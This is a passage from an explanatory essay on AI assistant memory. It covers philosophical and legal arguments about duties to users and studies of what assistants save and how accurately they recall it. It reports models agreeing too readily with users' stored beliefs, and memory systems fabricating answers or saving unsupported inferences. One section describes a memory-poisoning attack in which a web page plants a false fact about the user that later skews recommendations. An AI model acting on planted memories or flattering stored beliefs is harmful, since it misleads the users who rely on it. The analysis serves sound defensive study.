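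Critics have also argued that the theory mistakes things that constantly affect a person's thinking for parts of that thinking, an error they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, which defends the extended mind, replies that only reliable and lasting connections like Otto's count as signs of an extended mind. An assistant's notes raise a further difficulty because they are connected to both the user and the software. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies Otto's conditions to the software and argues that a fast store inside an AI agent's process can serve as the agent's extended working memory. So even if the notes belong to an extended system, the conditions alone may not establish that the system is the user.

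### Is tampering with a memory an assault?

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), Carter and Palermos took up the moral consequence that Clark and Chalmers had only mentioned. They argued that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault, and that an object can be such a part if the person has integrated it into their thinking in the right way. They concluded that intentionally compromising such an object is plausibly an assault, not just damage to property.

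They illustrate this with two people whose laptops a hacker ruins. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way they think, and only this owner is the victim of an assault. By the same reasoning, wiping a ChatGPT account's memory would be worse if the user had built it up over years than if they had opened the account yesterday.

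Carter and Palermos require a feedback loop instead of Otto's four conditions. The person and the object must continuously affect each other. Phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail this test, and so does a shopping list, because the list affects the person but the person's thinking doesn't keep changing the list. A saved memory that stays unchanged until someone needs it looks much like the shopping list. A derived memory does better because what the user writes changes the summary, the summary changes the answers, and the answers influence what the user writes next. These two versions of the same theory would therefore lead a provider to opposite conclusions about which memory to treat as part of someone's mind. Past endorsement favours the note the user asked for, while the feedback test favours the summary that the software rewrites.

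Carter and Palermos consider the objection that people can replace a device and restore its data from a backup. They answer that bionic limbs may also become replaceable one day, and breaking one on purpose would still be an assault. They accept that backups make damage to today's hardware less serious, but this moves the problem to the online accounts that hold the backups. If those accounts are part of who people are, they write, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple may have greater legal responsibilities than people have so far recognized.

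The argument has gaps. Its first premise concerns a part of a person, but the theory of the extended mind concerns only a part of a mind. Spolaore (2026), in *From extended minds to extended persons*, finds that the theory is compatible with persons having non-biological parts but doesn't entail that they do without further assumptions. Assault also requires intent. A hacker who rewrites someone's medication list acts with intent, but an engineer whose faulty update corrupts a million summaries does not. Accidental harm of this kind is likely to affect many more people.

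Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* that calling damage to a mind-extending object an assault either just follows from a decision to use the word "person" more widely, or depends on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault always protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. Ruiz Rivera also doubts that the hypothesis can reliably support legal protections. Chatterjee, in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues by contrast that the law should treat unlawful interference with these objects as a violation of the body, akin to battery or false imprisonment.

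Ruiz Rivera's first point is hard to answer. Burning Otto's notebook would do him terrible harm whether or not it was part of his mind, because he could no longer manage his daily life. Carter and Palermos say something similar about people with dementia or brain damage, for whom the technology may be irreplaceable. The harm is serious because of what the person can no longer do. This is a good reason to take more care of a record the more its owner needs it, and it holds without settling where the mind ends.

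### Invited reliance

The neighbour with the porch light owes nothing because they never encouraged anyone to rely on it. If they had told someone "I'll leave the light on for you", turning it off without warning that person would be wrong, even though the light is theirs.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon stated a principle for such cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People who intentionally or negligently lead someone to expect a certain course of action from them, and have good reason to believe that the person will suffer a significant loss if they don't follow it, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. They can do what the person expects, but a timely warning or compensation may be enough. Scanlon thinks that a promise creates a stronger duty, which is to do what they promised unless the other person agrees to release them.

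The law contains similar ideas. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who undertakes a service for another person, even for free, can be liable if they are careless and the other person suffers physical harm because they relied on them. This applies when the provider should recognise that the service is necessary to protect the other person. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), Britain's House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to a stranger who relied on its statement about a customer's finances.

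AI providers invite reliance by offering memory as a reason to use their products and mostly turning it on by default. The loss is also foreseeable, since the experiments on offloading show that people put less effort into remembering when they expect to have a record later. A user whose record of an appointment disappears is worse off than if nobody had offered to keep it, because they would have written it in a diary or tried harder to remember it.

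Scanlon's principle also explains why a warning has to come early. Telling the user that the assistant doesn't save health details is a reasonable step only while the user can still write down the new dose.

One weakness of this argument is that a provider could use a disclaimer to avoid the obligation. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had given its opinion "without responsibility", and a provider could likewise promote its assistant's memory on one page and disclaim responsibility for it on another. Morally, this shouldn't work if the product keeps giving the opposite impression. Someone who has watched an assistant recall their children's names for a year has reason to expect it to remember, whatever the small print says, and a provider that ignores this is at least negligent about what people expect.

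The other, more serious weakness is that the duty extends only as far as the expectation. A provider that openly told its users it would show their memories to advertisers could do so without breaching this duty to anyone who had read the notice. To prohibit this, there must be some duties that the stronger party can't remove by announcing that it won't perform them.

### Trusted roles

Doctors and lawyers have duties of this kind. They are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in the interests of the people who depend on them. A lawyer who secretly profits from a client's confidences can't defend this by saying that the client kept hiring them.

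The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending such duties to online companies as "information fiduciaries". *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes a definition of the term as a person or business that, because of its relationship with someone, has taken on special duties about the information it obtains. Balkin argues that people depend on these companies, that the companies encourage trust while keeping their operations secret, and that users can't monitor what happens to their information. From this he derives duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, which he thinks should also bind anyone who receives the data from the company. He allows that these duties may be narrower than a doctor's and may vary with the kind of trust a business invites.

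The distinctive duty is loyalty, which *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes as an obligation to refrain from self-dealing, or using a position of trust for one's own benefit. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have had trouble sleeping since a divorce. Using this to suggest a quieter hotel would be loyal, but using it to choose the moment when the user is most likely to buy something would be disloyal, even if the company never showed the information to anyone else. The distinction matters in practice because Microsoft's Copilot may draw on saved memories to personalise ads if the user allows it.

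Balkin was writing about companies such as Facebook and Uber, but his comparison fits an assistant better. People describe their symptoms to it and ask what to do, much as they would with a doctor. Lee (2024) notes in *Towards Ethical Personal AI Applications* that human therapists follow strict confidentiality rules, while an AI used for therapy may not guarantee the same privacy.

The main critics of the idea are Lina Khan and David Pozen. In Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, and in the article it introduces, they agree with Balkin that the harms call for legal intervention but doubt that this is the right kind. A company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. If the company earns more by exploiting its users' information, a duty of loyalty to the users would conflict with those duties. Khan and Pozen conclude that the proposal would address only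 a small part of the problem, and could do even that "only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders" (quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021).

A later Delaware case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, gives some support to their description of directors' duties. A shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the interests of investors who also own shares in many other companies and lose money when Meta harms the wider economy. The Delaware courts dismissed the claim and accepted that the directors could manage Meta for the benefit of its shareholders as investors in Meta alone. If directors need not consider losses that Meta causes to its shareholders' other investments, it is hard to see why they would have to put users first without a law that required it.

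But a law could require it. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a company that obeys a statute protecting its users doesn't betray its shareholders, just as a factory owner doesn't by obeying a pollution limit. This answers the claim that the two duties are logically incompatible, but it also means that users can't count on the relationship alone to protect them. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* notes that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, and argues that Balkin's idea is more useful as a model for legislation. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* reports that later work has partly met the objection from corporate law, but that critics also complain that loyalty is vague and will not scale to large platforms.

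This reply does not resolve the other worry in Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), that the framework encourages complacency about the power of dominant companies and the surveillance that pays for their services. A bargain that Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain suggested in 2016, which Pozen describes in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, illustrates the worry. Companies could choose to become information fiduciaries, and in return a federal statute would override many state and local laws on privacy and data security. Users could then have fewer rights than before, even if those rights were described in grander terms.

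The conflict of interest also varies in severity between providers. A provider funded by subscriptions loses money when users feel betrayed and leave, while one funded by advertising has an ongoing reason to find other uses for what its assistant remembers. A duty of loyalty would help users of ad-funded assistants the most, but their providers also have the most reason to resist it.

### Unequal memory

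A provider that never disclosed what its users told it could still have an advantage over them because it remembers more. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, define memory power asymmetry as a situation in which one side of a relationship is much better able to record, keep, retrieve and connect their shared history, and can use it selectively in ways the other side can't. Economists usually study cases in which a seller knows something the buyer never knew, whereas here the user was present for the whole history but has forgotten most of it.

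Dorri and Zwick describe a user who disputes a refused loan. The provider cites archived conversations, and the user has no record to answer with. Even without a dispute, whoever holds the archive can choose which episodes to bring up and summarise what "usually" happens. Users may come to need the archive to manage their affairs, and over the years it may also build up a detailed record of their fears and weaknesses. On this account, the imbalance exists even if the company is kind and never abuses it, because people who know everything they say will be kept may start to censor themselves.

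The argument builds on Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009). For most of history, as Dorri and Zwick quote him, "forgetting has remained just a bit easier and cheaper than remembering". Friends forget each other's worst remarks, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. Digital storage has reversed this, so deciding what to erase now takes more effort than keeping everything. Mayer-Schönberger therefore wanted to reintroduce forgetting, for example by giving information an expiry date.

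Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual, and its claims are propositions for others to test. One is that memory improves well-being up to a point and harms it beyond that, perhaps once a system keeps years of information from every part of someone's life. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows where that point is. They also write as though AI remembered nearly everything accurately, while current assistants lose details and get the dates of trips wrong. A provider's advantage comes mainly from how long it keeps records and how easily it can search them. If the only record is inaccurate, the user can be worse off than if it were accurate.

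Dorri and Zwick recommend forgetting by design, but they also recommend giving people the same access to the records as the company has. Either can reduce the inequality between them. Full access would help the user with the refused loan, while deletion might leave them without evidence. Access does much less for someone who wants to stop being reminded of a bad year. The argument from power therefore doesn't always favour erasing records, and the case for erasing them rests more on the value of being able to change.

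### Permanence and decay

The four arguments have different consequences for the things a user might be owed.

| Argument | Keeping | Deleting | Guarding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended mind | Keep the record intact and don't rewrite it without the user | Only when the user wants it | Treat tampering as harm to a person | No objection to relying on it completely |
| Invited reliance | Keep what users have reason to expect, or warn them in time | Do what the delete button leads them to expect | Take reasonable care against foreseeable loss | Be clear about limits while people can still make other arrangements |
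| Trusted role | Keep what serves the user | Don't hold on to information for the company's own benefit | Keep confidences, including from the company's own advertisers | Don't encourage dependence for profit |
| Unequal memory | Keep less, and let users see all of it | Let old information fade by default | Keep different parts of a life separate | Support the user's own memory and let them take the record elsewhere |

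Otto's case conflicts most sharply with Mayer-Schönberger's argument. If the ink in Otto's notebook faded after a year, the notebook would be useless to him, but Mayer-Schönberger would see the fading as protecting its owner from their past. Users also don't all want the same thing. People with AI companions, programs designed for friendship or romance, often demand continuity and object when a company erases or alters a companion's memory. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes this as the reverse of the usual case for forgetting.

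Making the rule depend on how a record was created resolves part of the conflict. Otto chose to write down the museum's address, just as a user might ask an assistant to remember an allergy, and that choice is a reason to keep the record. The case for forgetting is strongest for records that nobody chose to keep, such as an inference from forty late-night chats that the user is lonely. A reasonable default would be to keep what users ask the assistant to remember until they withdraw the request, and to let the system's own inferences expire unless the user confirms them. This gives the past-endorsement condition a practical use even if it fails as a theory of belief.

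The rule would sometimes go wrong. A person who mentions in passing that a certain pill gave them a rash may need that remark in ten years and never think to save it. For information like this, asking the user before deleting it would be safer than keeping everything or deleting it without notice.

The arguments also conflict over whether users should learn to manage without the record. If it were part of the user's mind, there would be no reason to practise without it. But a loyal adviser would want the client to cope if the adviser were away. A provider that wants to promote this independence has to do so openly, for instance by making it easy to keep a copy somewhere else. It can't do so by making its memory less reliable, since that would break the expectation it has created.

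### Who can owe anything?

On a strict view, only people and companies can owe anything, although it is natural to say that an assistant owes its user the truth. To owe something is to be answerable for it, which means that the person wronged can demand an explanation, an apology or compensation, and others can impose a penalty. A language model has no money to compensate anyone, and no court can fine it. Its developer decides how to train it, and the provider can replace it overnight with another model under the same name. On this view, "the assistant should be honest" sets a standard for a product, just as "the brakes should work" does, and the people who make and sell the product owe it to the user to meet that standard.

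Even if a model could have duties, the provider would still have its own, just as a hospital remains responsible for its records when a nurse is also at fault. Someone might think a model can have duties because models now respond to reasons, and because Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to the model. Anthropic explains that it uses such words because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, and because it may be desirable to encourage some human-like qualities. That is a decision about training, and it doesn't settle whether a model can have duties. If the model were treated as the only responsible party, the user would have nobody to hold to account. Lee lists model creators, users, infrastructure providers and regulators among those with a stake in who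 is accountable for harm, and without a clear division of responsibility, each can blame the others.

It is sensible to divide the obligations according to what each party can do. Suppose a user writes, "Forget what I told you about my pregnancy." The model can call the deletion tool, stop mentioning the subject and tell the user accurately what the tool has and hasn't removed. It can't erase a backup or change how long the company keeps its logs. The provider has to build a deletion tool that reaches every copy, limit which employees can read what remains, and keep the information away from the advertising system. Lawmakers can hold the provider accountable if it doesn't, and can set minimum protections that companies can't weaken to compete. Data protection statutes already do this in part.

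Responsibility for keeping memories is divided in the same way. In conversation, the model can distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred, and can say when it finds no record. The provider is responsible for storing information accurately, warning users about what the memory leaves out, and letting them see where an entry came from. The law is most needed when a provider's interests differ from its users', or when the provider is about to shut down and no longer has a reputation to protect.

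### What the developers have promised

Developers have published standards for the model's share of these obligations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic released that January, asks Claude practically never to lie or actively deceive anyone, even with white lies, although it does not list honesty among its absolute rules. This would rule out telling a user that something is saved when it isn't, or presenting a guess as a recollection. The constitution also lets companies that build products on Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests.

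Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, the model should by default neither state falsehoods nor deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Developers who build on the model can partly override this default, for example by giving the assistant a persona. The Model Spec also forbids the model from steering users to further its own agenda and from treating revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Both documents caution against fostering unhealthy reliance.

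These are substantial commitments to honesty, but they fall short of a fiduciary's loyalty. Both companies generally rank their own rules above instructions from the businesses that use their models, and those businesses' instructions above users', whereas a lawyer's client does not rank below two other parties. The documents also govern the model's behaviour, while people at the company decide how long to keep a memory and whether to sell advertising against it. A model could follow every rule about honesty and describe those decisions accurately, and the user could still have no power to change them.

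Training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about where it falls short. A user whose assistant invents a memory can point to the published standard, but neither document is written as a contract entitling them to a remedy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public statements mislead consumers, so a published promise may have some legal force, but only if the regulator decides to act.

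## What should an assistant keep, and how accurate must it be?

An assistant that never lies about its records can still mislead its user if the records are wrong or lack a fact the user needs. The assistant now makes most of the decisions about what to record, which the user would make with a paper diary.

### What ChatGPT chose to save

The best evidence of what assistants keep comes from real accounts. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their copies and donated them to research. The histories include every entry ChatGPT saved with its "bio" tool, so the researchers could match each one to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

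Users had asked for only 4 percent of these entries. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and counted the other 96 percent as entries ChatGPT made unprompted. A word search can miss requests phrased in other ways, but it would have to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the entries.

The researchers gave the entries to another model, GPT-4o, along with the GDPR's definitions. It classed 28 percent of the entries as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Thirty-five percent of participants had health information in their memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked.

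The 28 percent figure is probably too low under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Almost every entry tied to someone's account should meet that definition. GPT-4o seems to have picked out entries with obvious personal details, such as a name or an occupation, and its labels matched the researchers' only 74 percent of the time in a sample of 100.

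Measured by a similar method, 52 percent of entries held psychological information, such as wishes, plans, feelings or beliefs. One entry recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and couldn't easily see their doctors. A provider that stores such a note has reason to expect that someone will depend on its product.

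Dash and colleagues also found that, on average, 84 percent of the words in a memory appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, which they report as 84 percent of memories being grounded in what users had said. The overlap was 47 percent when they compared each memory only with the message that prompted it. Overlap is weak evidence that a memory is true, since "User is allergic to penicillin" would score well against a message about the user's sister's allergy. And because the comparison included earlier memories, one mistaken memory could raise the score of the next.

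In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. But the two lowest ratings cover about 185 entries, nearly three for each person who had any. Most were probably as harmless as the one about Nirvana. A similar inference would matter more if someone asked about the side effects of lithium for a friend and the assistant saved that the user takes lithium.

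### What Claude leaves out

By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics, which Anthropic says include health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity. Users can turn on a setting to include them, which Claude offers in a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive. Once the setting is on, Claude notifies them whenever it saves a sensitive item so that they can check it. Even if the user asks, Claude doesn't save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

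Suppose someone with epilepsy asks Claude about sleep, travel and a new job. By default, they have to mention the epilepsy each time or get advice that ignores it. If they opt in, Claude still won't save a diagnosis they mentioned last month until they repeat it. The offer to opt in appears only once, so a user who dismisses it in January may not remember in June that Claude isn't keeping track of their seizures. One setting also covers all sensitive topics, so someone who wants Claude to remember their epilepsy also lets it save their religion, though they can delete that entry afterwards.

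Users can't opt in to having the assistant remember their immigration status. The rule protects people who could face arrest or deportation if the information got out, but some of them need to remember a visa date. It also protects them less than it may appear to, because the conversation stays in the chat history. Only paying users can search that history for the date, so free users lose the reminder even though Anthropic still has the text. A neutral note such as "important deadline on 14 March" would keep the date without the status, and so would an ordinary calendar.

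The same approach works for many health needs. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use AI assistants or had cut back on them. Participants mostly told assistants what they needed and saved the diagnosis for medical questions or for when they expected the label itself to help. "Suggest only places I can reach without stairs" is useful in almost any conversation and names no condition. Memory spared participants from explaining themselves repeatedly, but it also led assistants to bring up their disabilities when they were irrelevant.

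Twelve interviews suggest that asking permission for every remark is the wrong remedy, though they are too few to show how common these experiences are. Four of the eight participants who discussed such a control didn't want it. Taheri and colleagues found more interest in deciding where a fact may be used, how long it stays and who can see it, and in knowing where it came from.

Leaving things out also carries risks for some users. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, a 2026 interview study of people with AI companions, several participants worried more about platforms losing their data than about platforms having too much of it. A sensible compromise would be for the assistant to ask once whether to save each sensitive subject, when the user first mentions something they are likely to need again, and to remind them later if it still isn't saving that subject.

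### Facts about other people

Users also tell assistants about their families, colleagues and former partners. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect this kind of information, focuses on data about several people at once, such as contact lists and AI meeting notes. Those people may not know the record exists, and they have no settings page where they can correct it.

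An assistant can still keep such facts. Someone who looks after their mother needs a record of her tablets, her doctor's name and her next appointment as much as they need a record of their own. But the mother's interests limit what else the assistant should save. It doesn't need to keep a guess about why she is depressed, or a friend's diagnosis that came up once in a question about what to cook. It also has to record who each fact is about. If it saves "takes lithium" without the friend's name, the provider has both exposed the friend's health and made the user's record wrong.

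### The summary leaves things out

OpenAI states that the memory summary a ChatGPT user can check doesn't necessarily include everything ChatGPT can draw on. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The "Sources" list under an answer may also omit some of what shaped the answer. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five assistants, found that visible memory revealed about 20 percent less than the products had stored.

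If the summary doesn't mention a user's divorce or allergy, the user therefore can't tell whether that fact is in ChatGPT's memory.

A short summary makes sense because few people would read a complete one. The provider could still let users open the full record from it, and state plainly on the page that the summary is partial, since many users won't work this out for themselves. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China and found that some believed an assistant's memory ended with the chat window, while others thought remembering meant adding their messages to the model's training data. Participants wanted to review and edit what the system had inferred about them.

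### One cancelled trip, four kinds of mistake

In the earlier example, a user cancelled their July trip to Singapore without telling ChatGPT. If in September the memory still lists the trip as upcoming, it is stale. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works*, that saved memories often became stale and could contradict one another.

If dreaming then changes the entry to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", as in OpenAI's example, it replaces a stale entry with a wrong inference. A user who later asks ChatGPT to list their foreign trips for a visa application could declare a trip they never took. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would have been just as current and also true. An assistant can safely change a plan to the past tense on its own, but it needs evidence that the plan was carried out before recording it as something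 the user did.

If ChatGPT makes the revision in the background without telling the user, a user who sees only the new version may believe it, as most people did in the experiments in which researchers secretly altered their lists. They might notice that a plan had become a fact if they saw both versions.

Loss is the hardest of the four to notice. When a summary is shortened to "travels to Asia for work", it omits the date and the plan but contains no false statement for the user to correct.

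Many changes are harder to detect than a date passing. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases in which a later remark made an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers asked each model whether the user still cycles to work, made a request that wrongly assumed they do, and asked for a commuting plan. The best model was right 55.2 percent of the time. Models often found the newer remark but failed to act on it. Developers have since released stronger models, but the difficulty isn't only a lack of intelligence, because the leg will heal and the old memory will become true again.

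Outdated facts do a great deal of damage when they reach the model. On a test by Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, the success rate was 75.8 percent when the retrieved facts were current and 6 percent when stale ones were among them. Their remedy is to let different kinds of fact fade at different speeds. A fact's weight in the search falls as

w = 2^(−t/h)

where t is its age in days and h is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight. They give travel details and other logistics a half-life of 4 days, and facts about a person's identity 19 days. After a month, the time of a flight has less than 1 percent of its original weight, while the name of an employer has about a third. Their system also handles replacement sensibly: "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" doesn't.

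Fading works poorly for some of the facts people rely on most. An allergy is as true after ten years as on the first day. Mullick and Tüzün treat long-term conditions the same way as facts about identity, but an allergy that nobody had mentioned for a year would still have almost no weight, and the system would need its other search methods to find it.

### How well do current systems recall?

OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT show how often its memory fails but not why, and independent tests help to explain where the errors arise. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain search of the original chats with six research systems that turn conversations into summaries, facts or linked notes. The plain search beat the best memory system on each benchmark, by 78 percent to 64 on one and 56.2 to 53.9 on the other. The model scored only 22 to 24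 percent when given as much of the chat history as would fit, with no search.

The results varied by question type. For each type, the table shows how the best version of each approach performed on the first benchmark, under a tighter limit on how much text the model received.

| What the question required | Searching the original chats (% correct) | Best memory system (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
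| Something the user said in one chat | 98.4 | 90.6 |
| Something the assistant said in one chat | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| A fact that had since changed | 88.9 | 79.2 |
| Facts spread over several chats | 74.4 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning about dates and times | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Recognising that the chats held no answer | 70.0 | 76.7 |

Both approaches are good at finding a single remark and much weaker when the answer depends on time or on several conversations. The memory systems did better only at recognising when a question had no answer.

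To find out why the systems otherwise fell behind, Zhou and colleagues skipped the search and gave the model exactly the entries that came from the relevant passages. Four of the six systems still did much worse than the original chats, so they had lost needed information when they wrote their entries. The other two had kept it, but their own searches often failed to find it. These were research systems running on a fairly small model, and a company's product may do better. Still, the result is a strong reason to keep the original chats behind any summary. It also shows a tradeoff between accuracy and privacy, since the most reliable record contains everything the user said.

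Better memory writing can reduce the loss. The *HaluMem* benchmark (2025) has separate tests for how accurately a system extracts facts, updates them and answers from them. On its shorter version, *MemReader* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically to write memories made 94.6 percent of the required updates correctly and missed 5.1 percent. Zep, an established memory system, made 47.3 percent correctly and missed 52.3 percent. Zep almost never wrote a false update, so a user who checked its entries for invented facts would have found few and would not have noticed the missed updates.

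### Memories that turn up in the wrong place

A correct memory can still spoil an answer. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which ChatGPT had taken from earlier chats. It removed the sign when he asked. Memory caused a bigger problem when he tested whether a model could work out where a photo had been taken. The model already had his home town in its memory, so he had to start the experiment again.

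*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this problem and for a worse one, in which memories make a model agree with the user too readily. Each test gave the model 4 to 16 memories about an invented user and then a question. In 200 tests, the memories came from unrelated parts of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. In another 200, the memories included the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. The last 100 checked whether the model used a memory when it should.

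The median model failed 53 percent of the tests with irrelevant memories and 97.8 percent of those that invited agreement. These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations that cause failures and counted a test as failed if any one of three answers was bad. A model that failed 53 percent of tests by this rule could have given bad answers as little as 18 percent of the time, but one that failed 97.8 percent must have given them at least about a third of the time.

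Irrelevant memories caused the most trouble when facts about a user's education influenced answers about health. Models also applied the user's traits to other people the user asked about, which could make advice for a parent or friend wrong.

An assistant that agrees too readily is a particular danger to people who use it as their memory. Someone who decided last year that stress caused a symptom may ask about it again, hoping for a fresh view. If the assistant has stored that belief and defers to it, the user may mistake their own old guess for confirmation.

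Filtering memories by relevance prevents some failures but causes others. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50 percent to zero, and failures from agreeing too readily with the user fell from 88 to 14 percent. But failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20 to 97 percent, so the filter had in effect switched the memory off. Having another model choose the memories caused fewer failures to use relevant ones, but it also prevented fewer of the other failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did comparatively well both at ignoring irrelevant memories and at using relevant ones, failing 18 percent of the tests with irrelevant memories and 2 percent of those that required a memory. All the models in the study are now at least a generation old, but the results suggest that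 a model can learn to use memory when it matters without bringing it up everywhere.

### Memories that someone else planted

Another person may also trick an assistant into saving something false. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues showed that a document or web page can cause an assistant to store an invented fact about the user. The entry has no effect until the assistant retrieves it weeks later, in an unrelated conversation, and acts on it. For example, a page could plant the claim that the user prefers a certain brand, and so influence the assistant's shopping recommendations.

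This matters for accuracy as well as security, because the user can't trace the bad advice to a page they closed long ago. One defence is to reject any fact about the user that comes only from someone else, but that also rejects honest sources. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a careful model on 220 questions about an invented user's records, and the model declined to answer a few because the only evidence was something like a relative's email. A user whose sister emails them the date of a family wedding would want the assistant to keep it. Labelling the date "From an email your sister sent on 4 May" solves more of the problem than rejecting it, because the user and the model can then judge how far to trust it.

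### How accurate is accurate enough?

No single percentage will do, because mistakes differ so much in their cost. Let a be the probability that the assistant's answer is right, W the cost to the user of acting on a wrong one, and C the cost of checking somewhere else. Answering without a warning makes sense when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of checking:

(1 − a)W < C, which means a > 1 − C/W

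If a bad restaurant tip is twice as bad as having to look the place up, the assistant can answer plainly once it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If taking the wrong dose is a thousand times as bad as having to call a pharmacist, the threshold is 99.9 percent. None of the overall recall scores above comes close to that. So for medicines, legal deadlines and money, the assistant should show the original message along with its answer, or tell the user to check.

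This only works if the assistant can tell when it has little evidence for an answer, and many systems still answer when they have none. In Mullick and Tüzün's tests, Mem0, a widely used memory system, fabricated 45.1 percent of its answers, compared with 22.4 percent for their own system. In each of those cases, "I have no record of that" would have served the user better.

### What a trustworthy entry looks like

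For the cancelled trip, a good entry might read: "On 12 May, you said you were planning a work trip to Singapore for July 2026. You have not since said that you went." This is longer than OpenAI's version, but the user can check every part of it.

Keeping the source also lets the assistant correct mistakes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens when a memory keeps a conclusion and drops the working behind it. In one example, a user buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and a mistake about the pens leads to a total of $55 instead of $46. If the memory holds only "the total is $55", the model can't correct it when told the pens were wrong, because it no longer has the prices. About half of the eight models tested confidently repeated the wrong total, though with an empty memory they would have admitted they didn't know. Storing the prices instead of the total let models recover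 the right answer without using more space. A medication record has the same weakness if it holds a daily total but not the separate doses.

Sources take work to provide, but Claude and ChatGPT already show some. The provider has to attach the date and origin when the system writes the entry, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards. The provider should also label inferences, both on the settings page and in the text the model reads. An entry like "User likes Nirvana" doesn't show that this was a guess. If the entry is instead "may like Nirvana; asked for similar bands", the model can present it as a guess in conversation, and the user can correct it.

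An assistant must also keep earlier versions of a memory, so that a user can undo a bad revision. Gemini keeps a history of changes to its summary. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories, but only on some plans and platforms. Version history would be more useful for derived memories, which the software rewrites without being asked. The history should cover at least the changes the user hasn't seen, and the assistant must erase it when the user deletes the fact.

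Users also need to hear about a loss while they can still repair it. When Anthropic moved its users to Claude's new memory in 2026, it warned that some information might not have carried over. Until 9 September, they could export the old memory and paste the missing parts back in. This helped only if they noticed the loss before the deadline, and people are bad at noticing what they no longer remember. A list of the entries that had failed to transfer would have made the losses much easier to find. Someone who first needed a lost fact in October would have had to recover it from their own copy or the original chat, if either existed.

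## What does it take to forget something on request?

Some users can't get rid of information they regret sharing with an assistant. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 such regrets from 146 people in the United States. Some had told an assistant more than they meant to while they were upset, drunk or short of sleep. Several had already deleted the information or asked the assistant to forget it, but still wondered whether it was "truly gone".

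An assistant uses a user's remark to write a reply, the reply joins the chat history, and later replies can draw on both. By the time the user wants the remark forgotten, there may be several copies of it, some in the assistant's words.

### Why deleting one message is not enough

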